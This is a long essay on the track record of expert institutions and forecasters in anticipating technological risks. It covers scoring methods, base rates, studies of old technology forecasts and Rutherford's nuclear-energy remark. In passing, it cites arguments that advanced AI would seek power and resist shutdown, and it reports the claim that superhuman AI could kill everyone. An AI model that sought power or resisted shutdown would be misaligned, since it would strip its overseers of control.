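# The track record of expert institutions in anticipating technological risks

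## What does it mean for an institution to anticipate a technological risk?

Expert institutions are the scientific societies, academies, regulators, government departments and advisory panels with a recognised duty or authority to judge a technology. Governments and the public rely on them to notice when an invention is going to hurt people, early enough for someone to prevent the harm. Their record is mixed. Officials took no action on some hazards for decades after the first credible warnings, and some alarms were about harm that never happened.

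People often argue that if a technology were truly dangerous, experts and governments would already be acting on the danger, and since they are not, the danger is probably not serious. The strength of this "argument from inaction" depends on how reliably institutions have acted when a danger was real, which we can check, at least roughly, against the historical record.

In *Facing ai extinction*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) recalls that before 2012 he knew the arguments that advanced AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, he attributed their lack of worry mostly to culture and history. Several rounds of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded.

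Gooen (2021), in *Why don't governments seem to mind*, asked why governments showed a similar calm about companies that were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. As far as Gooen could tell, governments treated these companies like any other exciting technology firm, though they would have reacted differently to a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal. One explanation, popular with readers, was that the companies were overconfident and AGI was unrealistic, which is more or less the argument from inaction. But commenters also suggested that governments plan badly for anything decades away, and that the American agencies most likely to notice the risk have little legal freedom to respond publicly. One pointed out that governments were neglecting pandemic preparedness even during a pandemic.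 If explanations like these are right, governments' calm in 2021 had little to do with how dangerous AGI would be.

### Capability, harm and action

The word "anticipate" can refer to three different achievements. An institution can forecast what a technology will be able to do and by when. It can identify the harm that will result. And it can act on the warning to reduce that harm, for example with a rule, a ban or a redesign.

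Consider a hypothetical government fire-safety panel that predicts that within ten years household batteries will store enough power to run a block of flats overnight, at a price most landlords can afford. The prediction is right almost to the year. The panel also correctly concludes that a damaged battery gives off toxic, flammable gas, and that a battery in a stairwell could cut off the residents' only way out. It recommends a ban on stairwell installation. But the housing ministry writes the building code. It revises the code every eight years, has just finished a revision, and hears from installers that the stairwell is the only place with room. The ministry adopts the ban sixteen years after the panel's report, following several fatal fires.

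The panel foresaw everything that mattered. Yet a tenant who assumed in the twelfth year that these things were safe because there was still no rule would have been wrong, even though the ministry had a correct report on file. The lag, meaning the time between the first credible warning and the first effective measure, was sixteen years.

The management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman divide the same process differently, into three tasks for leaders: recognition of a threat, prioritisation and mobilisation, as West summarises in *Best In Brief*. Their scheme helps with the battery case because it separates the ministry's low ranking of the problem from its difficulty in getting anyone to act. It helps less with technology in general, because "recognition" covers both the capability and the harm, and different people tend to be good at recognising each. An engineer may know how much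 energy a battery will store in ten years but not what its fumes do to a lung.

### The four outcomes

If we set aside for now what an institution foresaw, there are four possibilities, depending on whether the danger was real and whether the institution acted.

| | The institution acted | The institution did not act |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | Warning heeded | False negative |
| The danger was not real | False alarm (false positive) | Correct restraint |

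A false negative is a real danger that an institution dismissed or did not act on. A false alarm is a warning that institutions acted on, or that many people believed, but that proved unfounded. Some false alarms therefore belong in the bottom right of the table, namely those that the public believed but the institution rightly did not act on. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection made up mostly of false negatives, uses nearly the same definitions, but counts a case as a false positive only if governments regulated.

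The table is harder to use than it looks, for two reasons. First, an institution may act late, as the housing ministry did, so whoever fills in the table has to decide how late is too late. Reporting the delay is usually more honest than forcing a yes or no. Second, reducing one type of error tends to increase the other. A regulator could eliminate false negatives by acting on every warning it received, but it would then raise many false alarms. A long list of dangers that regulators missed therefore does not by itself show that they were careless. We would also need to know how many warnings they rightly ignored, and hardly anyone records those.

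### Scoring a forecast

The table sorts outcomes into categories, but a forecast can be more or less right. When forecasters give probabilities, standard methods can measure how accurate they were.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she calls 70% likely happen. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters had put the chance of rain below 20%, but only half the time when they had put it at 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but they greatly overestimated the chance of rain when they gave high probabilities.

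Calibration is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling rainy days from dry ones. In its modern form, it is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

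A forecaster might give a probability of 0.8 to an event that later occurs and 0.3 to one that does not.

- The gap on the event that occurred is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which squares to 0.04.
- The gap on the event that did not occur is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, which squares to 0.09.
- The Brier score is the mean of the two squares: (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065.

Someone who answered 0.5 both times would have scored 0.25. If both events had gone the other way, our forecaster would have scored (0.64 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.565. The worst possible score is 1, for being completely certain and wrong every time. Brier's own formula added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. As Brier wanted, it also gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe, so they gain nothing by hedging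 or feigning certainty.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

How good a score is depends on how hard the questions were. Brier compared forecasters' scores with the score from always predicting the base rate, which is how often something happens in a whole class of cases. In his example it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a forecaster with no skill could have said 0.3 every time and scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.095, and the difference measures the forecasters' skill.

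Everyone agrees on the reference class for a forecast of rain, but not on the one for a new technology. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero and that any estimate of the threat from technology should start there, though it grants that the past is an imperfect guide. But nobody could ever have counted a different number, because people can only count if humanity has survived. One could also choose a different class. Krueger points to the species that humans outcompeted by being cleverer. Many of them are extinct, so this class gives a base rate well above zero. I don't think either class tells us much about the risk.

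A base rate is a starting estimate, and the likelihood ratio determines how far a new observation should move that estimate. The ratio is how much more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. A wet pavement is far more probable if it has rained than if it hasn't, so the ratio is high and the pavement is good evidence of rain. If an observation is equally probable either way, the ratio is one and the observation is not evidence for or against the claim.

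The argument from inaction takes the fact that no institution is acting on a technology as evidence that the technology is not dangerous. If institutions nearly always act on real dangers, inaction is much less probable when the danger is real than when it is not, so the likelihood ratio is far below one and inaction is reassuring. If institutions leave real and imaginary dangers alone about equally often, inaction is almost no evidence either way. We have to use the track record to judge which of these is closer to the truth.

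Philosophers have studied the same inference in everyday life. Sanford Goldberg of Northwestern University, writing in the Illinois Times, describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply because he thought he would have heard about it. Such reasoning sometimes works. For example, anyone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can be confident that it is standing. Goldberg considers the inference fairly safe when the facts are easy to observe, competent reporters would manage to publish them, and the reports would reach the person drawing the conclusion, but his friend's newspapers did not cover the subject much. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, build on Goldberg's account and defend the slogan that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, but only for sources whose coverage is reliable.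 They list among Goldberg's conditions that enough time has passed for the news to arrive.

That condition on time matters a lot for institutions. If regulators typically take twenty years to act on a real danger, then five years of inaction is likely whether or not the danger is real. The condition on observability is also hard to apply, because the worst effects of an unfinished technology cannot be observed yet.

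### Why the record is hard to score

All of this assumes that someone can look up what the experts predicted and mark it right or wrong, but often no one can. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, looked for lessons in past forecasts of ten years or more and found disappointingly few.

The most obvious problem is vague wording. One can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But reasonable people could disagree about whether a program that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would fulfill a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Many forecasts from the period have this problem.

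Most long-range forecasters also gave no probabilities, or wrote "likely" without saying how likely. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50% confidence but overconfident if she claimed 90%. Without probabilities, we can't calculate a Brier score or measure calibration. Open Philanthropy adds that the sponsors of even the best-known exercises apparently never checked the forecasts afterwards, which probably gave forecasters little incentive to be accurate.

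Some predictions also lack a clear date. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the same foundation, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Arb also had to guess, on a scale of one to five, how far each prediction had departed from the conventional wisdom of its day.

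Even then, Karnofsky had no benchmark for a good result. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his studies of political experts by giving each question a fixed set of answers, so he knew how often random guessing would succeed. Old forecasts rarely allow this comparison with chance. Karnofsky looked over the writers' predictions and judged their record to be fine. The software engineer Dan Luu judged the record of futurists to be quite bad, and disagreed with Karnofsky and Arb by name. His long post on futurists is the subject of *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

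Scorers also know how things turned out, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began studying this bias partly because of Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, he recalls her account of how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports experiments in which he gave readers an ending to a historical episode. They rated that ending as more likely than they otherwise would have, whether or not it was true. They were largely unaware of the effect, and overestimated what they and others would have known beforehand.

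It has become less clear how robust this finding is. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed, one of them in 2025. A separate 2022 experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that participants gave the actual outcome a mean probability of about 61% under hindsight instructions and about 50% under foresight instructions. The experiment is also somewhat reassuring, because people who had already learned the outcome lowered their estimates when asked to judge as if they had not. The practical lesson for anyone studying old warnings is to work from what people wrote before the event, including the warnings that competed for attention at the time.

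A selection effect, the distortion that comes from choosing cases because of how they turned out, can mislead even a scorer who avoids hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, cite leaded petrol and Chornobyl as catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, answers with Malthus's prediction of a population disaster and with Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Either side could easily add examples, but no number of them would show how often warnings come true. Karnofsky tried to avoid this effect when he picked his three writers, who were famous for their stories and had not been selected because their predictions came true.

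A last difficulty is that a warning can prevent the harm it predicts, as may have happened with Y2K. Programmers spent years repairing software before the date, and one would expect an uneventful New Year whether the repairs worked or there had been little to repair. If the housing ministry had banned stairwell batteries in the first year, there would have been no fires, and the installers could have called the ban a needless expense. Real dangers that institutions dealt with in time are therefore liable to be counted as false alarms. An investigator can sometimes tell the two apart by looking at what happened in a country or company that ignored the warning.

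## How accurate are expert forecasts of technology?

Several researchers have scored old lists of forecasts item by item. One of the most famous lists comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at the think tank RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, and the book brought together five years of the institute's work on the future. Kahn and Wiener named a hundred technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century.

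*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight people with backgrounds in industry and academic science judged a hundred forecasts from *The Year 2000*. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), each judge independently graded every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), and a forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or better. About 45 passed. The best grades went to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and lasers. The worst went to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence.

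Accuracy differed greatly between fields. When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. He suggests that anyone looking in 1967 could already see this equipment getting steadily better and cheaper, and could forecast well by assuming that the trend would continue, whereas there was no similar trend for hibernation.

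Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result than 45%. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were coming. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to arrive by 2000, and he has a good argument for that reading. The book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or a probability of between 17% and 83% for each. They therefore presumably put each of the original hundred above 83%. A forecaster who gave each of the hundred a 90% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

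It is harder to say whether 45% is a good result in itself. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same innovations, so we don't know how surprising the list looked at the time. Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were also so ambiguous that the judges could reasonably disagree about whether they had come true.

### Military technology

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found a similar gap in accuracy between forecasts about information technology and those about other technologies. Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts about 2020 from 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own areas of expertise from 0 ("not true at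 all") to 1 ("entirely true"). The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for those about weapons, protection and vehicles.

Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were much less accurate, but they were also graded more strictly. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in any technologically developed country had qualified a working system in tests, offered it for sale or put it to experimental use. A forecast about a weapon could therefore count as correct even if no army had adopted it. Their judges could also give partial credit, but rarely did.

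Some of the 81 forecasts directly contradict each other. Two sources predicted that combat aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, while another predicted no laser weapons on any ground or air platform. The average describes the whole pool of forecasts, so a general who had relied on just one source could have done considerably better or worse.

A bigger limitation, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count technologies that arrived without any of their sources predicting them. They consider such a miss as serious as a false prediction. It may be more serious for anticipating risks, because nobody can warn about the effects of a technology they haven't thought of. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, still puts accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition.

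### Getting the date right

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported much lower success rates in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They found that 38–39% of technology forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of those looking further. Much of the difference probably comes from how they treated dates. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so a 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2000 was right only if the technology arrived between 1997 and 2003. The Army researchers counted a forecast as right if the technology arrived at any time up to 2020.

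Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. The researchers thought that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and that quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

One of the team, Carie Mullins, repeated the exercise twice at the same consultancy, now called Bryce Space and Technology. Her 2012 study for the US Defense Department again found that quantitative methods did better than expert opinion. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), written for Open Philanthropy, extended the work to economics, population, energy and the environment. Her team took forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and the Club of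 Rome's *Limits to Growth*, and could establish the outcomes of 435 of them. About 35% of the forecasts succeeded under the same 30% rule. The results for the five main methods were as follows.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends qualitatively | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

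Experts appear to do very badly in the last row, but 60 of its 61 forecasts came from one document, a 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. Some of the study's forecasts seemed to have already come true when they were made. For instance, it predicted that by 1984 the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament", which sounds much like the bazooka of 1942. Mullins and her team assumed in such cases that they were probably misreading the forecast. This one study isn't enough to judge all expert opinion.

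The first row covers three documents whose forecasts varied a lot in accuracy. Trend-based forecasts succeeded 68% of the time in a NASA report on space, but in only two cases out of ten in a United Nations report on agriculture.

Mullins's figures also cast doubt on whether experts are good at predicting that something will happen at all. In the slightly smaller sample she used for statistical tests, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from numerical trends. Again, this result mostly reflects Gordon and Helmer.

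Older evidence suggests that expertise adds little. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

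The forecasts that Mullins checked did not become less accurate over longer periods. They succeeded 34% of the time at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the permitted error grew with the length of the forecast, so these rates do not show that thirty years ahead is as easy to foresee as ten. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, and a thirty-year forecast to within nine. The extra six years would matter to a government that needs to know when to have a rule ready. Her sample also had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so it could not show the early fall in accuracy that Fye's team found.

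### Japan's Delphi surveys

Most of these forecasts came from small groups of authors. Japan has instead polled large numbers of experts about every five years since 1971, using the Delphi method. The organisers send out the same questionnaire at least twice, and in the second round the experts can revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's. The answers tend to move closer together, and the organisers take the median as the forecast date. The fifth survey, published in 1992, drew 2,385 responses on 1,149 topics.

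Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that panels of experts later judged about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys to have come true in full or in part. The panels did not compare predicted dates with actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had happened, so a technology expected in 1985 that arrived in 2005 would have counted as a success.

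A large share of the successes were also only partial. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) charted how each survey's topics stood about twenty years later in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). The share that had fully come true appears to have fallen with every survey, from 28% for the first to 10% for the fifth. The topics may have become harder, since the organisers gradually added more on fundamental science. The institute later checked 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys for its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), and again found that about 70% had come true at least in part.

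Information technology also had a high share of topics that came true in full, according to Yokoo, while transport and energy had low success rates. Forecasts in medicine failed mostly for technical reasons, while in transport and energy, cost was often a serious obstacle as well. In communications, a different technology sometimes made the forecast irrelevant. In 1992, experts expected almost every country to be on an international network using ISDN, a digital telephone system, by 2004, but an alternative displaced it.

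The method has trouble with breakthroughs. In a survey conducted just before February 1997, the experts predicted that scientists would be able to clone livestock from body cells in 2015. That February, scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which can hide the opinions of a far-sighted minority. The second round may add to the problem. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that asking again brought opinions closer together, especially about dates. But seeing each other's answers can bring experts into closer agreement without making them better informed, and officials who read only the final median may not realise how much the experts initially disagreed.

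The headline results of these studies run from 14% to 76%, and the marking rules explain a good deal of the range.

| Study | What it covers | Treatment of dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 technology forecasts from 1967 | Had to arrive by 2000 | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts from the 1990s | Had to exist by 2020, if only experimentally | 76%, with partial credit |
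| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts of various lengths | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts of ten years or more in six fields | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |
| Yokoo | Five Japanese surveys, 1971–1992 | Not checked | About 70%, including partial successes |

### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Unlike these researchers, who all had to interpret old forecasts, Philip Tetlock collected new ones and waited for the outcomes. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Over about two decades, they gave tens of thousands of probabilities on questions such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same.

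On average, the experts Tetlock studied did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. They were no better in their own specialities than well-informed outsiders. But people who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, whom Tetlock called foxes, did better than hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big idea.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which teams forecast world events. Tetlock helped to lead the winning team, which identified "superforecasters", people with a measured record of accurate forecasts who were usually not specialists in the subject. Most of them remained unusually accurate in later years. Training in probability and working in teams also helped ordinary volunteers forecast more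 accurately.

The tournament's forecasters may be less accurate about the technology of 2050. Most of the tournament's questions resolved within about a year, and forecasters could update their answers as news came in. They also found out quickly when they were wrong, which helped them improve. Someone making a thirty-year forecast has almost none of these advantages. Tetlock has written that the experts in his first study did little better than chance on questions about five years away.

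There is a little direct evidence on longer-range forecasts. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published an analysis of political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some of which looked 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts decades ahead, at least on some slow-moving subjects. But nobody has yet followed superforecasters for thirty years to see whether their advantage lasts.

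### Why the futurists' record looks fine or terrible

For Karnofsky, Arb scored predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, in one of the few attempts to score individuals over such long periods. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. Among the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and that the scorers could judge right or wrong, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

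The writers' accuracy differs more on the hardest predictions, which Arb's scorers rated as well ahead of the trends of the time or oddly detailed. Asimov got 10 of 21 of these right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two in the air. Heinlein predicted a lot of outlandish space travel, and several of his successes were predictions that things that are probably impossible, such as time travel, would not happen.

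Karnofsky thinks one could call Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He leaves ambiguous predictions out of the percentages. If they counted as failures, Asimov would drop to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%.

Luu found much lower accuracy among futurists. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Of the three whose predictions were clear enough to score as a percentage, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

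Kurzweil's record shows how much an accuracy score depends on the choice of predictions and standards. Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy of 86%. Luu checked a list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited in support of this claim and found an accuracy of 7%. Karnofsky describes two other projects that scored predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Of the predictions for 2009, about as many were rated true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of those for 2019, almost three times as many were rated false or weakly false as true or weakly true.

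Luu argues convincingly that some of Kurzweil's predictions failed because he expected exponential growth almost everywhere and tended to round the evidence up to make it fit. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. In fact, the worldwide rate was about 0.3 years per year, mostly because poorer countries were catching up, and the American rate was lower.

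To find out what good forecasters do differently, Luu had to add people he remembered as accurate, including the programmer Steve Yegge, the economist Bryan Caplan and the early leaders of Microsoft. He concluded that accurate forecasters know their subject deeply and learn from past errors, while poor ones apply a few big ideas to everything. This resembles Tetlock's result about foxes and hedgehogs, though Luu says he had nearly finished his post before he read other people's evaluations. He admits, however, that he selected the good forecasters because he already thought they were good, so his comparison is weak evidence about what made them so. Caplan scored 100%, largely by betting against other people's bold claims, which shows that a high hit rate does not require much foresight about what will change.

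Karnofsky and Luu also examined the record for different purposes. Karnofsky was replying to people who dismiss all long-range forecasts, including those about AI. He argues that a claim about an enormously important development deserves attention even if it is no more reliable than Heinlein's guesses. Luu wanted to know whose methods to rely on when planning for the next few decades. A method that is right a third of the time may be good enough to justify looking into a possible disaster, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to build. So they could disagree about whether the record is fine even if they agreed about every individual prediction.

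### Do forecasters expect too much or too little?

Mullins found that long-range forecasts of events that did happen were about equally likely to give a date that was too early or too late. But this leaves out events that had not happened, because nobody can calculate how many years late they will be. Her tables give a date for only 236 of 423 forecasts. If we include the rest, forecasters seem to have expected too much change more often than too little.

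The economist John Kay came to a similar view of the Hudson Institute's work. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argues that someone in 1966 who extended the historical pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more change than happened. Electronics was the only large area in which they would have expected too little. Extending trends did well in the Mullins study, but Kay's example illustrates that the method works only while the trend lasts.

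Supersonic travel is an example of a trend that ended. Passenger aircraft had been getting faster for decades, and in the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last of them retired in 2003. Engineers had shown that such an aircraft could fly, but it was noisy, used a lot of fuel and was too expensive for most passengers. Kay makes a similar point about automated grocery shops, which were technically feasible when he wrote but which people did not want.

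With fusion power, the engineering itself has taken longer than people expected. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Clarke wrote in 1960 that factories might be using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea before the end of the century. No commercial fusion plant supplies electricity today. The Japanese experts were similarly optimistic about stopping cancer from spreading. Yokoo notes that they postponed the expected date in every survey. In 1992 they expected a practical treatment by 2007, but by the ninth survey they expected general clinical use only in 2032.

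Forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. They had been falling quickly for decades, so forecasters could have come much closer by extending the existing curve. Solar panels, like computer chips, are mass-produced, which gives manufacturers many chances to make them cheaper. Fusion reactors are huge individual projects, with no comparable record of falling prices to extend.

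### Which forecasts did better than chance?

To judge how accurate expert forecasts are, we need to know how often a random guess would be right. Mullins, unusually, calculated this. She imagined someone who picks a date at random from the next 36 years for an event that could happen at any time in the next 59. Under the 30% rule, this person would be right 21% of the time. Forecasts based on numerical trends, qualitative trends, models and scenarios all did clearly better.

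Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, but her test does not show this for expert opinion. She tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and expert opinion was not. In the sample she used, experts were right 17% of the time, slightly below the 21% expected from guessing. However, her imaginary guesser has an easier task than real forecasters, because every event on the guesser's list eventually happens. A random guesser would score below 21% on a list that included events that have not happened, such as human hibernation. The experts in her sample may therefore have had a little skill, but there is no good evidence of it.

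The field probably mattered at least as much as the forecasting method. Forecasts of computing and communications did unusually well in the American book of 1967, the military sources of the 1990s and the Japanese surveys, although none of the studies gives a proper chance rate for this area. One lucky author or one lenient panel is unlikely to explain success across all three. Economic forecasts did poorly, with a success rate of 18% in the Mullins study, again slightly below the chance rate.

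The effect of time horizon on accuracy is harder to assess. In the Mullins study, forecasts for ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years ahead all beat the 21% benchmark. The 14% that Fye and colleagues found beyond ten years would fall below it, though their forecasts came from different documents and might have had a different chance rate. The safest reading is that forecasts several decades ahead can beat guessing when they extend a steady trend, but that time horizon alone is a poor guide to whether to trust a forecast.

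Nearly all the forecasts in these studies were about whether a technology would exist or be in use, and very few were about whether it would hurt anyone. Wise compared predictions about technologies with predictions about their effects, and found that Americans between 1890 and 1940 were significantly less accurate about the effects. Since a warning is a prediction about effects, experts are probably worse at foreseeing danger than their success rates on new inventions suggest.

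## What do the famous expert denials of flight and nuclear energy show?

People who distrust expert forecasts usually cite a few famous mistakes rather than scored collections like these. Eliezer Yudkowsky did so in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, and the philosopher Toby Ord used the same examples in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. Both argued that leading experts, even some who went on to build the technology in question, have called it impossible or decades away when it was only a few years off. Ord concluded that a confident denial from eminent scientists is a good reason to doubt a technology, but not to "bet our lives against it".

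Yudkowsky also had an explanation, separate from the essay's better-known argument about how people in groups react to danger. He thinks experts who say "fifty years" mostly mean that they can't see how to do it, which feels the same to them whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. The most advanced group determines when the breakthrough comes, so experts outside that group are judging from out-of-date knowledge.

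In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Michael Aird (2020) largely agreed with Ord and Yudkowsky's conclusions but thought their examples were weaker evidence than the two had suggested. The strength of this evidence depends largely on what the experts actually said and how we know they said it.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science about turning one element into another. According to the next day's report in *The Times*, reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he called the bombardment of atoms with protons "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who hoped to get power from it was "talking moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, gives the phrase as "the merest moonshine".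 Its reporter called this a timely warning. On the previous page, the reporter had described how Lord Kelvin read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and still doubted that atoms could change at all.

Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so few protons in a beam hit their target, and the beam uses far more energy than those hits release. Backreaction compares the idea to running an engine on antimatter made at a particle accelerator. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that he also stressed that he meant "with our present knowledge", and that physicists including Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him.

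But he didn't always add that qualification. A 1939 biography quotes him as saying that "we are not likely ever" to control commercially useful atomic energy. Newspapers abroad dropped the qualification too. Two days after the speech, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine, as if he had announced a laboratory result.

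The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford was hiding his real opinion. On this theory, he knew that neutrons might release the energy, since they are uncharged and nuclei do not repel them, but he dismissed the idea in public because he dreaded a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that people would gain this energy before they had learned to live in peace. The theory is difficult to test, because a sincere denial and an insincere one would look the same in a newspaper. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's forecasting was better than his reputation suggests, but as Ord points out, anyone who trusted his public statements would still have been misled.

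### Szilard's idea and Fermi's ten per cent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany, read about the speech in London. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls that he was thinking about it on a walk and stopped at a red light on Southampton Row. As he crossed, it occurred to him that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element would do this, but he already had a good idea of the harm that might follow, because he had read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956.

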